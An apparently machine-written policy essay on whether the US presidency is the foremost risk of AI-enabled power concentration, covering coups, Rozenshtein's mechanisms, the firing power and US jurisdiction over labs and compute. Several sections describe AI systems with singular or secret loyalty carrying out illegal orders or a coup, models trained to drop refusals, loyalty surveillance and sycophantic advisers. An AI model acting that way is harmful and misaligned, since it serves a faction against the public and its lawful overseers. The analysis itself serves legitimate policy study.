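# Is the US Executive Branch the Foremost Risk of AI-Enabled Power Concentration?

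## The claim and the steps it depends on

Some researchers and legal scholars argue that a US president could use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to escape the limits that the law and other institutions place on the office. A stronger version of the argument is that the US executive branch is the foremost risk of AI-enabled power concentration, ahead of AI companies and foreign governments.

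The executive branch consists of the president and the departments, agencies and armed forces that answer to the president. Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, makes federal law, levies taxes, appropriates money and declares war. The president commands the armed forces, appoints senior officials and judges with the Senate's consent, and must see that the laws are "faithfully executed" under the Constitution's Take Care Clause. Federal courts, headed by the Supreme Court, decide cases and can hold a statute or a presidential order unlawful. Congress can remove a president if the House impeaches and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict. The fifty states have their own legislatures, courts and police, and run elections, including those for president.

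Much of a modern president's power comes from statutes in which Congress handed over authority for emergencies, trade or defence. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, counted more than 40 national emergencies still in force. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, also notes that the executive branch's millions of employees limit the president's power in practice, since nobody can supervise them all and they therefore have a great deal of autonomy. Under the unitary executive theory, the Constitution requires the president to control everyone who exercises executive power, but in practice that control has always been partial.

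Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that develop it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are known as frontier labs. They need compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run their systems. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing certain requests.

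In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter point out that human skill is spread across a whole population, whereas a single institution can control data centres and weights. They therefore expect the gains from AI to go to whichever institution can act as a unit, which among the three branches is the executive. Congress has 535 voting members, who divide along party lines more readily than they defend Congress as an institution.

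### Coups, autocratisation and lawful expansion

Power concentration is a shift of control over a society to one person or a small group that others can no longer check or remove. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a stricter definition, under which a handful of people would have to make all the important decisions about the future. By that definition, even a completed seizure of the US government would be only a step towards extreme power concentration, since no government today decides everything that matters. The first definition is the relevant one for a claim about the American constitutional order.

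In an AI-enabled coup, a small group relies on advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes two main forms of coup in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025). In a military coup, officers take over abruptly, by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, someone who already leads the state removes the remaining checks on the office. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), but mature democracies have rarely faced even an attempted military coup. Davidson thinks they are much less secure against executive coups.

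Autocratisation is the gradual dismantling of checks by an elected leader who maintains an appearance of legality. It can end in an executive coup, although observers may struggle to say when the coup occurred. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades. Its leaders filled the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changed the law to centralise power. Few of those steps would have looked like a coup at the time, but by 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian.

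An ordinary lawful expansion of presidential power can look similar. For example, Congress passes a broad emergency statute, a court interprets it expansively, and the president gains authority. Rozenshtein notes that presidents of both parties have sought such expansions. But power has grown without becoming concentrated in the sense above if Congress can still amend the statute, judges can still rule against the president and have their rulings obeyed, and voters can still elect someone else.

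### A hard case: complete enforcement of valid laws

Suppose a popular, fairly elected president orders the Department of Homeland Security to build one AI system that finds every person who has overstayed a visa and starts proceedings against each of them. Rozenshtein, who gives this example, thinks the Constitution might well allow it. Officials have always had to choose which violations to pursue. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* and related cases that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, because agencies have to ration scarce resources. Once AI removes the scarcity, a president can argue that the Take Care Clause permits complete enforcement, and perhaps requires it. A system that treated identical violations identically might also survive an equal-protection challenge more easily than uneven human judgement does.

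Congress set many penalties high on the assumption that prosecutors would focus on serious cases and let most small ones go, so complete enforcement would still make punishment harsher overall than any legislator voted for.

On the definitions above, this is a lawful expansion. Nobody has seized anything, the statutes are valid, and Congress, the courts and the voters all keep their powers. But the veto makes the case more borderline than it first appears. A president who likes the new severity can veto any bill that would soften it, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override. A change that required no vote in Congress could therefore survive with the support of little more than a third of one chamber. Congress has more leverage through its control of money, because the agency running the system needs new appropriations to keep going.

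The system could also be used against particular people. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let leaders use legal powers they now lack the staff to use, including selectively against political opponents. A president who enforced tax law to the letter against the other party's donors and ignored violations by his own would damage the opposition's ability to compete, even if every penalty was correct. This would be autocratisation even if the president were popular and the tax code valid.

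Forethought also imagines a popular president who replaces much of the executive branch's staff with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let the plan go ahead. This too might be lawful when it happens, but it is much closer to autocratisation than the visa case because it removes the people who could later refuse an unlawful order. The visa case also extends the president's reach, but officials in the department could still refuse an order, provided that humans still run it.

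### The seven premises

The claim that the US executive branch is the foremost risk of AI-enabled power concentration depends on seven premises. Here, "capacity" means what a president could do with the powers and technology available, and "likelihood" means how likely a president is to try and to succeed.

1. US law reaches the leading labs. (Capacity)
2. The president can compel these companies to cooperate, or press them until they do. (Capacity)
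3. Secrecy can hide the compulsion or pressure from Congress, the courts and the public. (Capacity)
4. AI removes the need for people who might refuse. (Capacity)
5. Past administrations abused comparable powers. (Likelihood)
6. Outside checks and the threat of punishment are too weak or too slow. (Likelihood)
7. No rival actor combines these advantages. (Comparison)

The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. Without the fourth, it is an old worry about a president pressuring an industry, and soldiers and civil servants could still obstruct the plan. Secrecy makes the danger worse, but the argument could hold without it, since elected leaders have often dismantled checks openly. The executive may not need to compel companies either, if they are willing to sell. Davidson told Filan that no explicit checks would stop the executive from demanding AI without guardrails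 for use across the government and the military, and that a few companies might have little bargaining power.

The sixth premise requires a president to get past the courts, Congress, state governments, elections and the prospect of prosecution, or to move faster than they do. If any one of these obstacles held, the argument would fail. But they may not fail independently. A president whose party controls Congress and who has appointed many of the judges faces several weakened checks at once.

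Writers differ on how capable the AI has to be. Rozenshtein says that today's tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for the growth in presidential power he describes. Forethought said in April 2025 that its risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of that time. The two positions are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Automated enforcement and mass surveillance need much less capable systems than a coup carried out by machines with no human help, so the fourth premise could be true for autocratisation years before it is true for a coup. The premise also depends on adoption. In May 2026 Lawfare's three authors wrote that frontier AI had yet to transform the executive branch, which adopts software slowly and clumsily. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that capabilities may level off, or that would-be usurpers may avoid relying on AI for fear that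 it will turn on them.

Only the seventh premise supports the word "foremost". The first six could all be true while some other actor posed a greater danger. The obvious candidates are the leadership of an existing autocracy and the head of a frontier lab, whose possible route to power *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* explores. The ranking also depends on whether risk is measured by likelihood alone or by damage as well. Davidson regards China and Russia as at very large risk of an executive coup, and puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by any route, at about 10 per cent, a figure he calls "very made up". On likelihood alone, his view counts against the claim. Including damage strengthens the claim if Forethought is right that a coup in the country leading AI development could give its leaders control over much of the rest of the world.

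### Who makes the case, and about whom

A search found no single text that states all seven premises, so the case has to be assembled from several authors, not all of whom share its conclusion. The Lawfare essay comes closest. It argues that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts, and that AI systems will by default neither refuse orders nor leak to the press, at a time when the checks on the presidency are already under strain. It does not compare the executive with other actors, and it says that AI should have some role in public administration. DiNapoli, also writing in Lawfare, in January 2026, accepts that AI could concentrate presidential power but sees the danger in information flowing up to a single model that serves the president, whereas Rozenshtein stresses presidential preferences flowing down through the agencies. Forethought names lab leaders,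 heads of state and military officials as the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup but does not rank them. It also observed in 2025 that every frontier developer was based in the United States, which supports the first premise.

The claim is about the office of the president, whoever holds it, because a president with no wish to abuse an automated executive branch would still pass it on to a successor who might. The Lawfare article predicts that AI will reach the federal workforce "in this administration or a future one". Some of the strains it lists are recent, such as mass firings of inspectors general (the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies) and attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards against government misuse. These mainly show what one administration is willing to do. Others have built up over decades under both parties and are better evidence about the office: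 routine declarations of emergency, the growth of agencies as the main place where national policy gets made, and Congress's habit of going along with presidents who act in areas the Constitution assigns to it.

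## How AI could replace the people a president now depends on

A president can do very little alone. Soldiers carry out deployments, officials write rules and decide cases, and government lawyers say whether an order is legal and defend it in court. Any of these people can refuse, delay, leak or resign. The fourth premise in the case against the executive is that AI could do their work without refusing, delaying, leaking or resigning.

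In the Lawfare essay, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter give several reasons why people sometimes resist a president. The law protects civil servants from punishment at work for refusing to break it, and a later administration could prosecute them if they break it. They also have moral, political and social commitments. None of this applies to an AI system by default, and the three scholars expect government systems to be built to obey officials, and ultimately the president, unless the law requires otherwise.

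Presidents can already appoint loyalists, but they have to earn and keep each person's loyalty. Once developers have trained an obedient AI model, an agency can run as many copies as its compute allows.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalties and exclusive access

In Forethought's threat model, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and identify three risk factors for a coup.

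An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it openly puts one leader's orders first. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this by default, because government and military systems would face close scrutiny, but they give an example of how it could happen. During rising tension with a rival power, a military buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without specifying which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the military bought the robots. A coup also wouldn't require automating the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

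Of the three risk factors, singular loyalty fits a president best. A president already has legitimate authority over the armed forces and the agencies, so demanding obedient AI systems would sound like an ordinary use of the chain of command.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its institution while covertly working for someone else. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them, although Forethought described the deception possible in early 2025 as basic and easy to discover. A president might have an official insert a secret loyalty, but Forethought thinks company executives are more likely to do so because they control how the systems are built. A president could also be the victim. In one Forethought scenario, the head of a centralised government AI project makes the military's new systems secretly loyal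 to himself and surrounds the White House with combat robots. Secret loyalties are therefore a stronger reason to worry about whoever runs AI development than about presidents.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use much more powerful AI than everyone else. A president could demand it on national security grounds, and a company's employees would struggle to prevent this. The president could then use the AI to plan political strategy, write propaganda or find weak points in constitutional safeguards. He could also ask it how to get singularly loyal systems into the military, and whether the systems already there would support a coup. Exclusive access doesn't require any agency to have automated its work, so it is the only route open to a president whose bureaucracy is slow to adopt AI. It gives the president much less of an advantage if Congress, the states and the opposition can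 use systems of similar quality.

### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Rozenshtein assumes much weaker AI. In his October 2025 lecture, he described five mechanisms that would strengthen the presidency. Four extend what a president can do, and the other gives the president more control over how the executive branch does it.

Rozenshtein begins with emergency powers. AI helps foreign attackers find vulnerabilities and strike quickly, so presidents would have more occasions to declare emergencies. He imagines an attack on the power grid, after which the president orders AI monitoring of network traffic and screening of financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays. The executive's own AI might also come to judge what counts as a threat. Rozenshtein says that emergencies used to be rare and temporary, but he also counts many that are still in force. Presidents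 were already declaring emergencies and leaving them in place without AI, and AI would speed this up.

Complete enforcement, which the visa example illustrates, is another of the five. It would remove the discretion that has traditionally let officials show mercy and consider context.

Information dominance relies on the government speech doctrine, under which the First Amendment doesn't restrict what the government itself says. Until now, a lack of staff and time has limited how much it could say. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a government AI system sends each voter a different defence of the president. A parent in Ohio sees invented local crime figures, while a law student next door reads that the investigation is a partisan attack on due process. The administration also persuades platforms to show fewer reports about congressional hearings. The doctrine may not protect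 the whole plan, because it covers the government's own speech and not the suppression of other people's. Rozenshtein's main evidence that such systems exist is a set of leaked documents about a Chinese company, GoLaxy. The documents offer little evidence of how well the method would work on Americans who also hear from the other party.

The national security mechanism combines speed with what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box", meaning inscrutable AI inside secret programmes. In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign AI probes the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. and a US military system counterattacks within a second. By the time an officer learns of it at 3:51, the system has disrupted foreign air defences and power supplies. The president finds out over breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later from CNN. This is a serious loss for Congress, but the president didn't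 make the decision either, so the example doesn't show that the power lost by the other branches goes to the president.

Rozenshtein considers the last mechanism, using AI as a proxy for the president's own preferences, the most dramatic because it would make the other four easier to use across every agency at once. It would also come close to putting the unitary executive theory into practice.

### The power to fire, and why it was never enough

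Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president. Supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that the president must be able to fire anyone who exercises that power. The Constitution has no clause on firing officials, so people have argued over this since the First Congress debated it in 1789.

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't require the Senate's consent before a president fired a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator, from being fired without good cause. That decision became the legal foundation for independent agencies, but the Court repeatedly narrowed it from 2010 onwards.

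In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities, and the Court ruled for him 6–3 on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials are accountable to the president only if he can remove them, and that the president is accountable to the people. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the Fed's distinct history. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now fire members of dozens of other commissions without cause.

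However, most people who might obstruct a president are ordinary civil servants. The majority opinion doesn't mention them, but it refers to the president's "subordinates". Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that language this broad could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argues that the opinion can defensibly be read to cover only the heads of agencies and commissions, because older precedents allowing Congress to protect lower-ranking staff still stand. Bednar nevertheless expects the administration to use the broad language against the civil service.

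Human resistance may also weaken long before AI replaces anyone. Bednar cites a recent survey in which 22.5 per cent of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In 2024, 72 per cent said they could report one without fear of reprisal. The questions were worded differently, but the gap is too large for the wording to explain much of it. Because morale fell before *Slaughter*, Bednar blames the administration's wider treatment of the civil service.

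Rozenshtein considers supervision the real limit on a president's control, because even a president who could fire anyone has nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies and can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Staff can delay or misread instructions, and many don't know what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen." A president can't fire someone for obstruction he never hears about. AI could supply the missing information, and *Slaughter* makes it easier for him to act on it.

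### An agency decision under a presidential model

Suppose the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, is drafting a rule on rural broadband. Today its specialists would settle most of the details, and the president might never hear of them. Under the scheme that Rozenshtein half-jokingly calls "TrumpGPT", White House staff would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, and FCC staff would have to submit their draft to it. The model would compare the draft with the president's statements on infrastructure, predict which parts he would dislike and flag them for revision. From time to time the White House would show the president a sample of the model's decisions and use his corrections to update the model.

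The president would then have influenced a rule on which he may have no opinion. The specialists could still object, but they could no longer count on escaping his attention. After *Slaughter*, he could probably also fire commissioners who overrode the model. The agency would still have to follow the legal procedure for making rules, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural requirements.

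In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith doubted that the model would correctly predict what the president wants. His example was a US attack in September 2025 on a boat that the government linked to drug smuggling, in which a military commander ordered a second strike. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein suspected that Trump would have wanted it as long as it brought no bad publicity, and acknowledged that Trump's preferences are unstable. A model trained on Trump's statements would also have had to predict the publicity.

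Rozenshtein answers that a model only has to follow the president's wishes more closely than officials do now. Suppose officials depart from those wishes in 10,000 of 100,000 decisions. A model that departed from them in 5,000 would still give the president a good deal more control. Rozenshtein expects the largest gains in obscure matters, where no political appointee is paying attention, and in routine decisions about individuals. For instance, an agency could run every asylum application through a scoring model, and each new president could make the scoring stricter or more lenient.

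The comparison leaves out what a president learns from officials who disagree. Goldsmith pointed out that officials bring up facts the president didn't know, and that a sensible president might prefer a model trained on an expert cabinet secretary. Rozenshtein agreed, but both thought that several such models, placed at different levels, would still strengthen presidential control.

Goldsmith also asked why this should be bad. Voters elect the president, not the bureaucracy, so a model that makes officials carry out the president's policies could make government more democratic. Roberts reasoned similarly in *Slaughter*. Rozenshtein replied that people should imagine the other party holding the same power, and that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may better reflect the public's will. Goldsmith's point is strong for lawful policies that a president campaigned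 on, but much weaker for orders that would damage elections, because the democratic case for presidential control depends on voters being able to remove the president.

*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes how his alternative to TrumpGPT, a single model in the Oval Office that gathers information from below, might work. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, imagines the president consulting a central interface connected to separate agents that draw on classified and unclassified data. There might be one agent for each department, or one each for briefings, legal analysis and criticism of plans. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance, and some presidential duties can't be delegated, so a president who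 merely approved the AI's advice might violate the Constitution.

A president using such a system would still need people or other AI systems to carry out orders. But the system could replace the advisers who tell a president that a plan is illegal or foolish. DiNapoli warns that AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, could create an echo chamber at the top of government. The two designs would also work well together, since a president who sees more of what the agencies are doing can correct the model that screens their decisions.

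### What DOGE did with staff emails

Rozenshtein gives an example that he says has already happened. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, was helping to shrink the federal workforce. Federal employees received an email titled "Fork in the Road" that offered them a way to resign, and in February they received another that told them to list five things they had done that week. Rozenshtein said in his lecture that DOGE had used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify replies to the first email, and had then used AI to judge from replies to the second whether people's work was "mission critical".

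The public evidence for the second claim is thinner. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cited three sources who expected the replies to go into a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Musk denied it, according to Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses* in The Independent. By December Rozenshtein himself was more cautious, telling Goldsmith that he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got. The personnel office dropped the weekly emails in August 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees*. There is good reason to think that DOGE planned to judge jobs this way, but no public proof that it did.

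AI may also have been used to monitor federal workers' loyalty, which is more troubling. *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* (Reuters, April 2025) cites two sources who said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to monitor workplace software for language hostile to Trump or Musk. Reuters couldn't confirm that such a system was running. The EPA denied using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE but didn't directly address surveillance. One manager reportedly warned staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do". Such a warning can silence people even if no one is reading their messages.

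DOGE's record also supports Goldsmith's doubts about the government's competence. ProPublica obtained the code and instructions that DOGE used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Experts found many flaws in them, including a reliance on older, general-purpose models that didn't suit the task. The engineer responsible, Sahil Lavingia, said he was sure mistakes had been made. But poor AI may not deter an administration that mainly wants cuts, since other people are harmed by the wrong decisions.

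### How far replacement has gone

Many known deployments of AI in government help officials do their work but leave the decisions to them. An official who drafts a memo with a chatbot can still refuse to send it. Fortune (2025) reported that about 1,500 federal workers had received GSAi, a General Services Administration chatbot whose development began under President Biden, for tasks such as drafting emails. The Department of Health and Human Services later gave all its employees access to ChatGPT, according to 404 Media. Some in government had larger ambitions. Thomas Shedd, for example, suggested that "coding agents" could replace employees across the government, according to Tech Policy Press.

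Military and security agencies have gone further. DiNapoli points to GenAI.mil, a platform that brings generative AI into military work, and to reports that senior Army officials have begun using AI in their decisions. Rozenshtein says that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, lets 20 people do what once took 2,000. He also cites a federal cybersecurity system that blocks suspicious connections automatically, and an AI-controlled F-16 that has fought human pilots in mock combat. Maven matters most for the fourth premise because, although the 20 remaining analysts can still object or leak, 1,980 others who might have done so no longer need to know about the work.

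Even with these changes, the executive branch would still need its staff. Rozenshtein conceded to Goldsmith that the government won't be fully automated within three to five years. But he thinks that making a president only 10 per cent more powerful would be a very important change, because the office already far outweighs Congress.

### Leaks, speed and hidden attribution

As AI agents take over more government work, they would weaken more checks than the chance that someone refuses an order. In the Lawfare essay, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list the structural risks that agents would leak less, act too fast for review and hide who is responsible for an action.

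The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed because people inside the government spoke up. Developers would have to build government AI to keep secrets, so officials might give it their most controversial work. AI could also work so fast that an unlawful action is over before anyone can ask a court to block it. People who sue afterwards have a harder case, especially against the federal government, and money may not repair the harm. An AI agent online also needn't reveal that it works for the government. If one hacked a rival politician, investigators might never establish who sent it.

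The same technology could make the executive easier to supervise. An agency can record every instruction an AI agent receives and everything it does, while a conversation between two officials may leave no trace. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether designers could make government systems send updates to congressional committees, answer subpoenas automatically or report wrongdoing. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund a presidential model unless it preserved prompts, outputs and logs.

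Logs only help if someone outside the chain of command can read them. A president can classify them or claim executive privilege, the right to keep certain deliberations confidential. Officials might not keep logs at all. One source told Reuters that DOGE staff communicated on Signal, an app whose messages can be set to disappear. Using it this way may have broken federal record-keeping rules.

### Who decides what law-following AI must refuse

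AI agents designed to follow the law would restore some of the lost resistance by refusing unlawful orders, including orders from the government that uses them. Companies already train models to refuse certain requests, and Rozenshtein thinks extending this to unlawful orders is sensible in principle. He told Goldsmith that how to do it is much less obvious.

An order to hack an opponent's email would be an easy case, but a president planning to seize power would probably offer a legal justification, perhaps written with AI's help. Forethought asks how much legal risk an AI system should accept, and what it should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about the law. A system that refuses whenever there is doubt will obstruct much legitimate work, and commanders may not trust it in a war, but one that accepts any plausible argument offers little protection.

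Someone must therefore decide which interpretation of the law the AI follows. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, could do this, but then the president's own appointees would define the limits on the president. The Lawfare essay already lists the growing use of such opinions to shield legally dubious actions as a concern. Judges would be more independent, and designers might be able to make agents comply automatically with court orders, but courts can issue those orders only after someone sues. Congress could write the rules into statute or make them a condition of buying AI. A president could veto such a law, or sign it and interpret it narrowly.

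A president might use *Slaughter* to argue that if everyone who exercises executive power must answer to him, Congress can't require a machine doing the same work to disobey him. Rozenshtein wants judges to hold that Article II allows Congress to regulate executive branch AI, but the question is open. Courts might be more willing to uphold a duty to keep records than a duty to refuse orders, because it resembles the general procedural rules that the Court has so far left alone.

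Enforcement depends on who controls the model. Llama's weights are publicly available, so, as Rozenshtein observes, Meta can't stop the government from using it. An administration could take an open model, train away its refusals and run it on government computers. Inspectors would need access to the systems in use, including classified ones, to discover this. Even an agent that followed the law perfectly would obey an order to enforce visa rules completely, because nothing in that order is clearly illegal.

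Forethought also recommends safeguards that don't rely on a model's legal judgement. Militaries should buy AI from several providers, and no single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. The United States could adopt the purchasing rule fairly easily. Limiting any one person's control is harder, since the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief of all the armed forces.

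## How much frontier AI lies within reach of US law

The premise that US law reaches the leading labs is easier to check than the other six. Five American companies develop most of the strongest AI models. The compute figures below are median estimates from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. They are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

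| Developer | Place of incorporation | Headquarters | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Delaware (parent company, Alphabet) | London; Alphabet's are in Mountain View, California | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Delaware (parent company, Meta) | Menlo Park, California | 996,000 |
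| SpaceXAI | Texas (parent company, SpaceX) | Starbase, Texas (SpaceX) | 615,000 |

Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because British law applies to its staff in London, but it still answers to an American parent.

The main developers outside the United States are Chinese. Alibaba and DeepSeek are headquartered in Hangzhou, and Moonshot and Z.ai in Beijing. Mistral, the leading French developer, is in Paris. Place of incorporation can be misleading. Alibaba's parent, for instance, is a Cayman Islands company, but the Chinese government has far more power over it than the Cayman authorities do.

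Epoch AI also combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. In its May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 150. The margins of error overlap, and stronger models have come out since.

### Where the compute is and who owns it

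Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. They counted machines by location, regardless of who owned or used them, and their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity.

A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), uses customs records to trace where AI chips ended up. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The US share may be rising. It was between 60 and 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's data.

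US authorities can give orders to an American company about machines it keeps abroad, so ownership matters as well as location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. An administration that wanted to stop either lab from operating could therefore put pressure on the lab's suppliers instead of the lab itself.

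Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which could be large. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents including smuggled and rented chips, with wide uncertainty, while Google alone owned around 5 million.

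### What a president can order, and what needs a statute or a court

US law applies most strongly to companies and people inside the country. Even there, a president can't command a private company without legal authority. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed it. Some statutes give presidents power over industry, notably the Defense Production Act, which lets them require companies to fill government orders first. Agents normally need a judge's warrant to search a lab. An agency can demand documents if Congress has given it that power, and the company can contest the demand in court. A president has more discretion over foreign researchers. Immigration law lets him bar foreigners from entering if he finds that their entry would harm US interests,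 so a researcher on a visa who leaves the country might not get back in.

US law also reaches data stored abroad, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Investigators generally need a warrant to read a customer's files, which means persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. A president can order intelligence agencies to spy on foreigners abroad without a judge's approval, but that order alone doesn't oblige a company to help.

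Congress wrote the CLOUD Act for criminal investigations, so it would be an awkward way to take a French lab's model weights from an Amazon server in Frankfurt. But if an American lab kept its weights on the same server, officials could use whatever legal power they had over the lab in the United States to make it send them a copy.

The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad, including chips, if American technology, software or equipment was used to produce them. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. A president can have the Commerce Department tighten or loosen such rules without a new statute, because Congress delegated the power in 2018. Congress also exempted these decisions from most of the usual court review, although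 the government must still go to court to prosecute violators.

Policy can change quickly and without a vote in Congress, as two measures in January 2026 show. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the Commerce Department announced that it would review exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The change largely codified what the administration had already said on social media. The next day, hours after a congressional hearing on AI competition with China, Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of advanced chips meant for customers outside the United States.

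Export controls mainly let a president withhold technology. He can stop TSMC from shipping chips to a foreign buyer, but the controls give him no right to use chips the buyer already has. US rules also generally allow Chinese customers to rent compute outside China, so restricting chip exports does not determine who may use the chips remotely.

American-owned data centres in other countries are subject to two governments. Suppose Microsoft runs one in the United Arab Emirates. A president could have the Commerce Department attach conditions to the licences for its chips. In a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act might also let the president forbid Microsoft to serve a particular foreign customer. Microsoft's engineers could carry out such an order remotely from the United States. But US agents couldn't enter the building without the host government's consent,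 and a US court's warrant doesn't bind the local police. The host could also seize the machines, or forbid Microsoft to hand over data that US law requires it to produce.

### Dependence on Taiwan and new capacity abroad

A single foundry in Taiwan makes nearly all the chips behind leading models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States can't yet make enough of these chips, and Tom's Hardware's *US trade deficit hits a record $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that moving production from Asia could take several years. American control over new supply therefore depends on a foreign company continuing to follow US rules, and on nobody blockading or invading Taiwan.

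Reliance on Taiwanese chips is a serious weakness for the US industry, but it does little to free a lab from the president's authority. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips, the ones already in American data centres would keep working and become more valuable. Epoch also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to a shock in semiconductor supply, so China would suffer more.

New data centres in the Gulf and Europe could eventually make more difference. Pilz and his co-authors list France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the governments investing in their own infrastructure. Most of these projects were small compared with the leading American ones, and they point out that Washington could cut off the projects' chip supply if they threatened US dominance. But a host government would still physically control any chips it had already installed.

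### Open-weight models and the value of a short lead

Compute isn't a perfect guide to capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, released five months earlier. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that Moonshot trained its model with less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used.

Kimi K2.5 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. No American order can recall copies that people have already made. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose weights are private, by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025.

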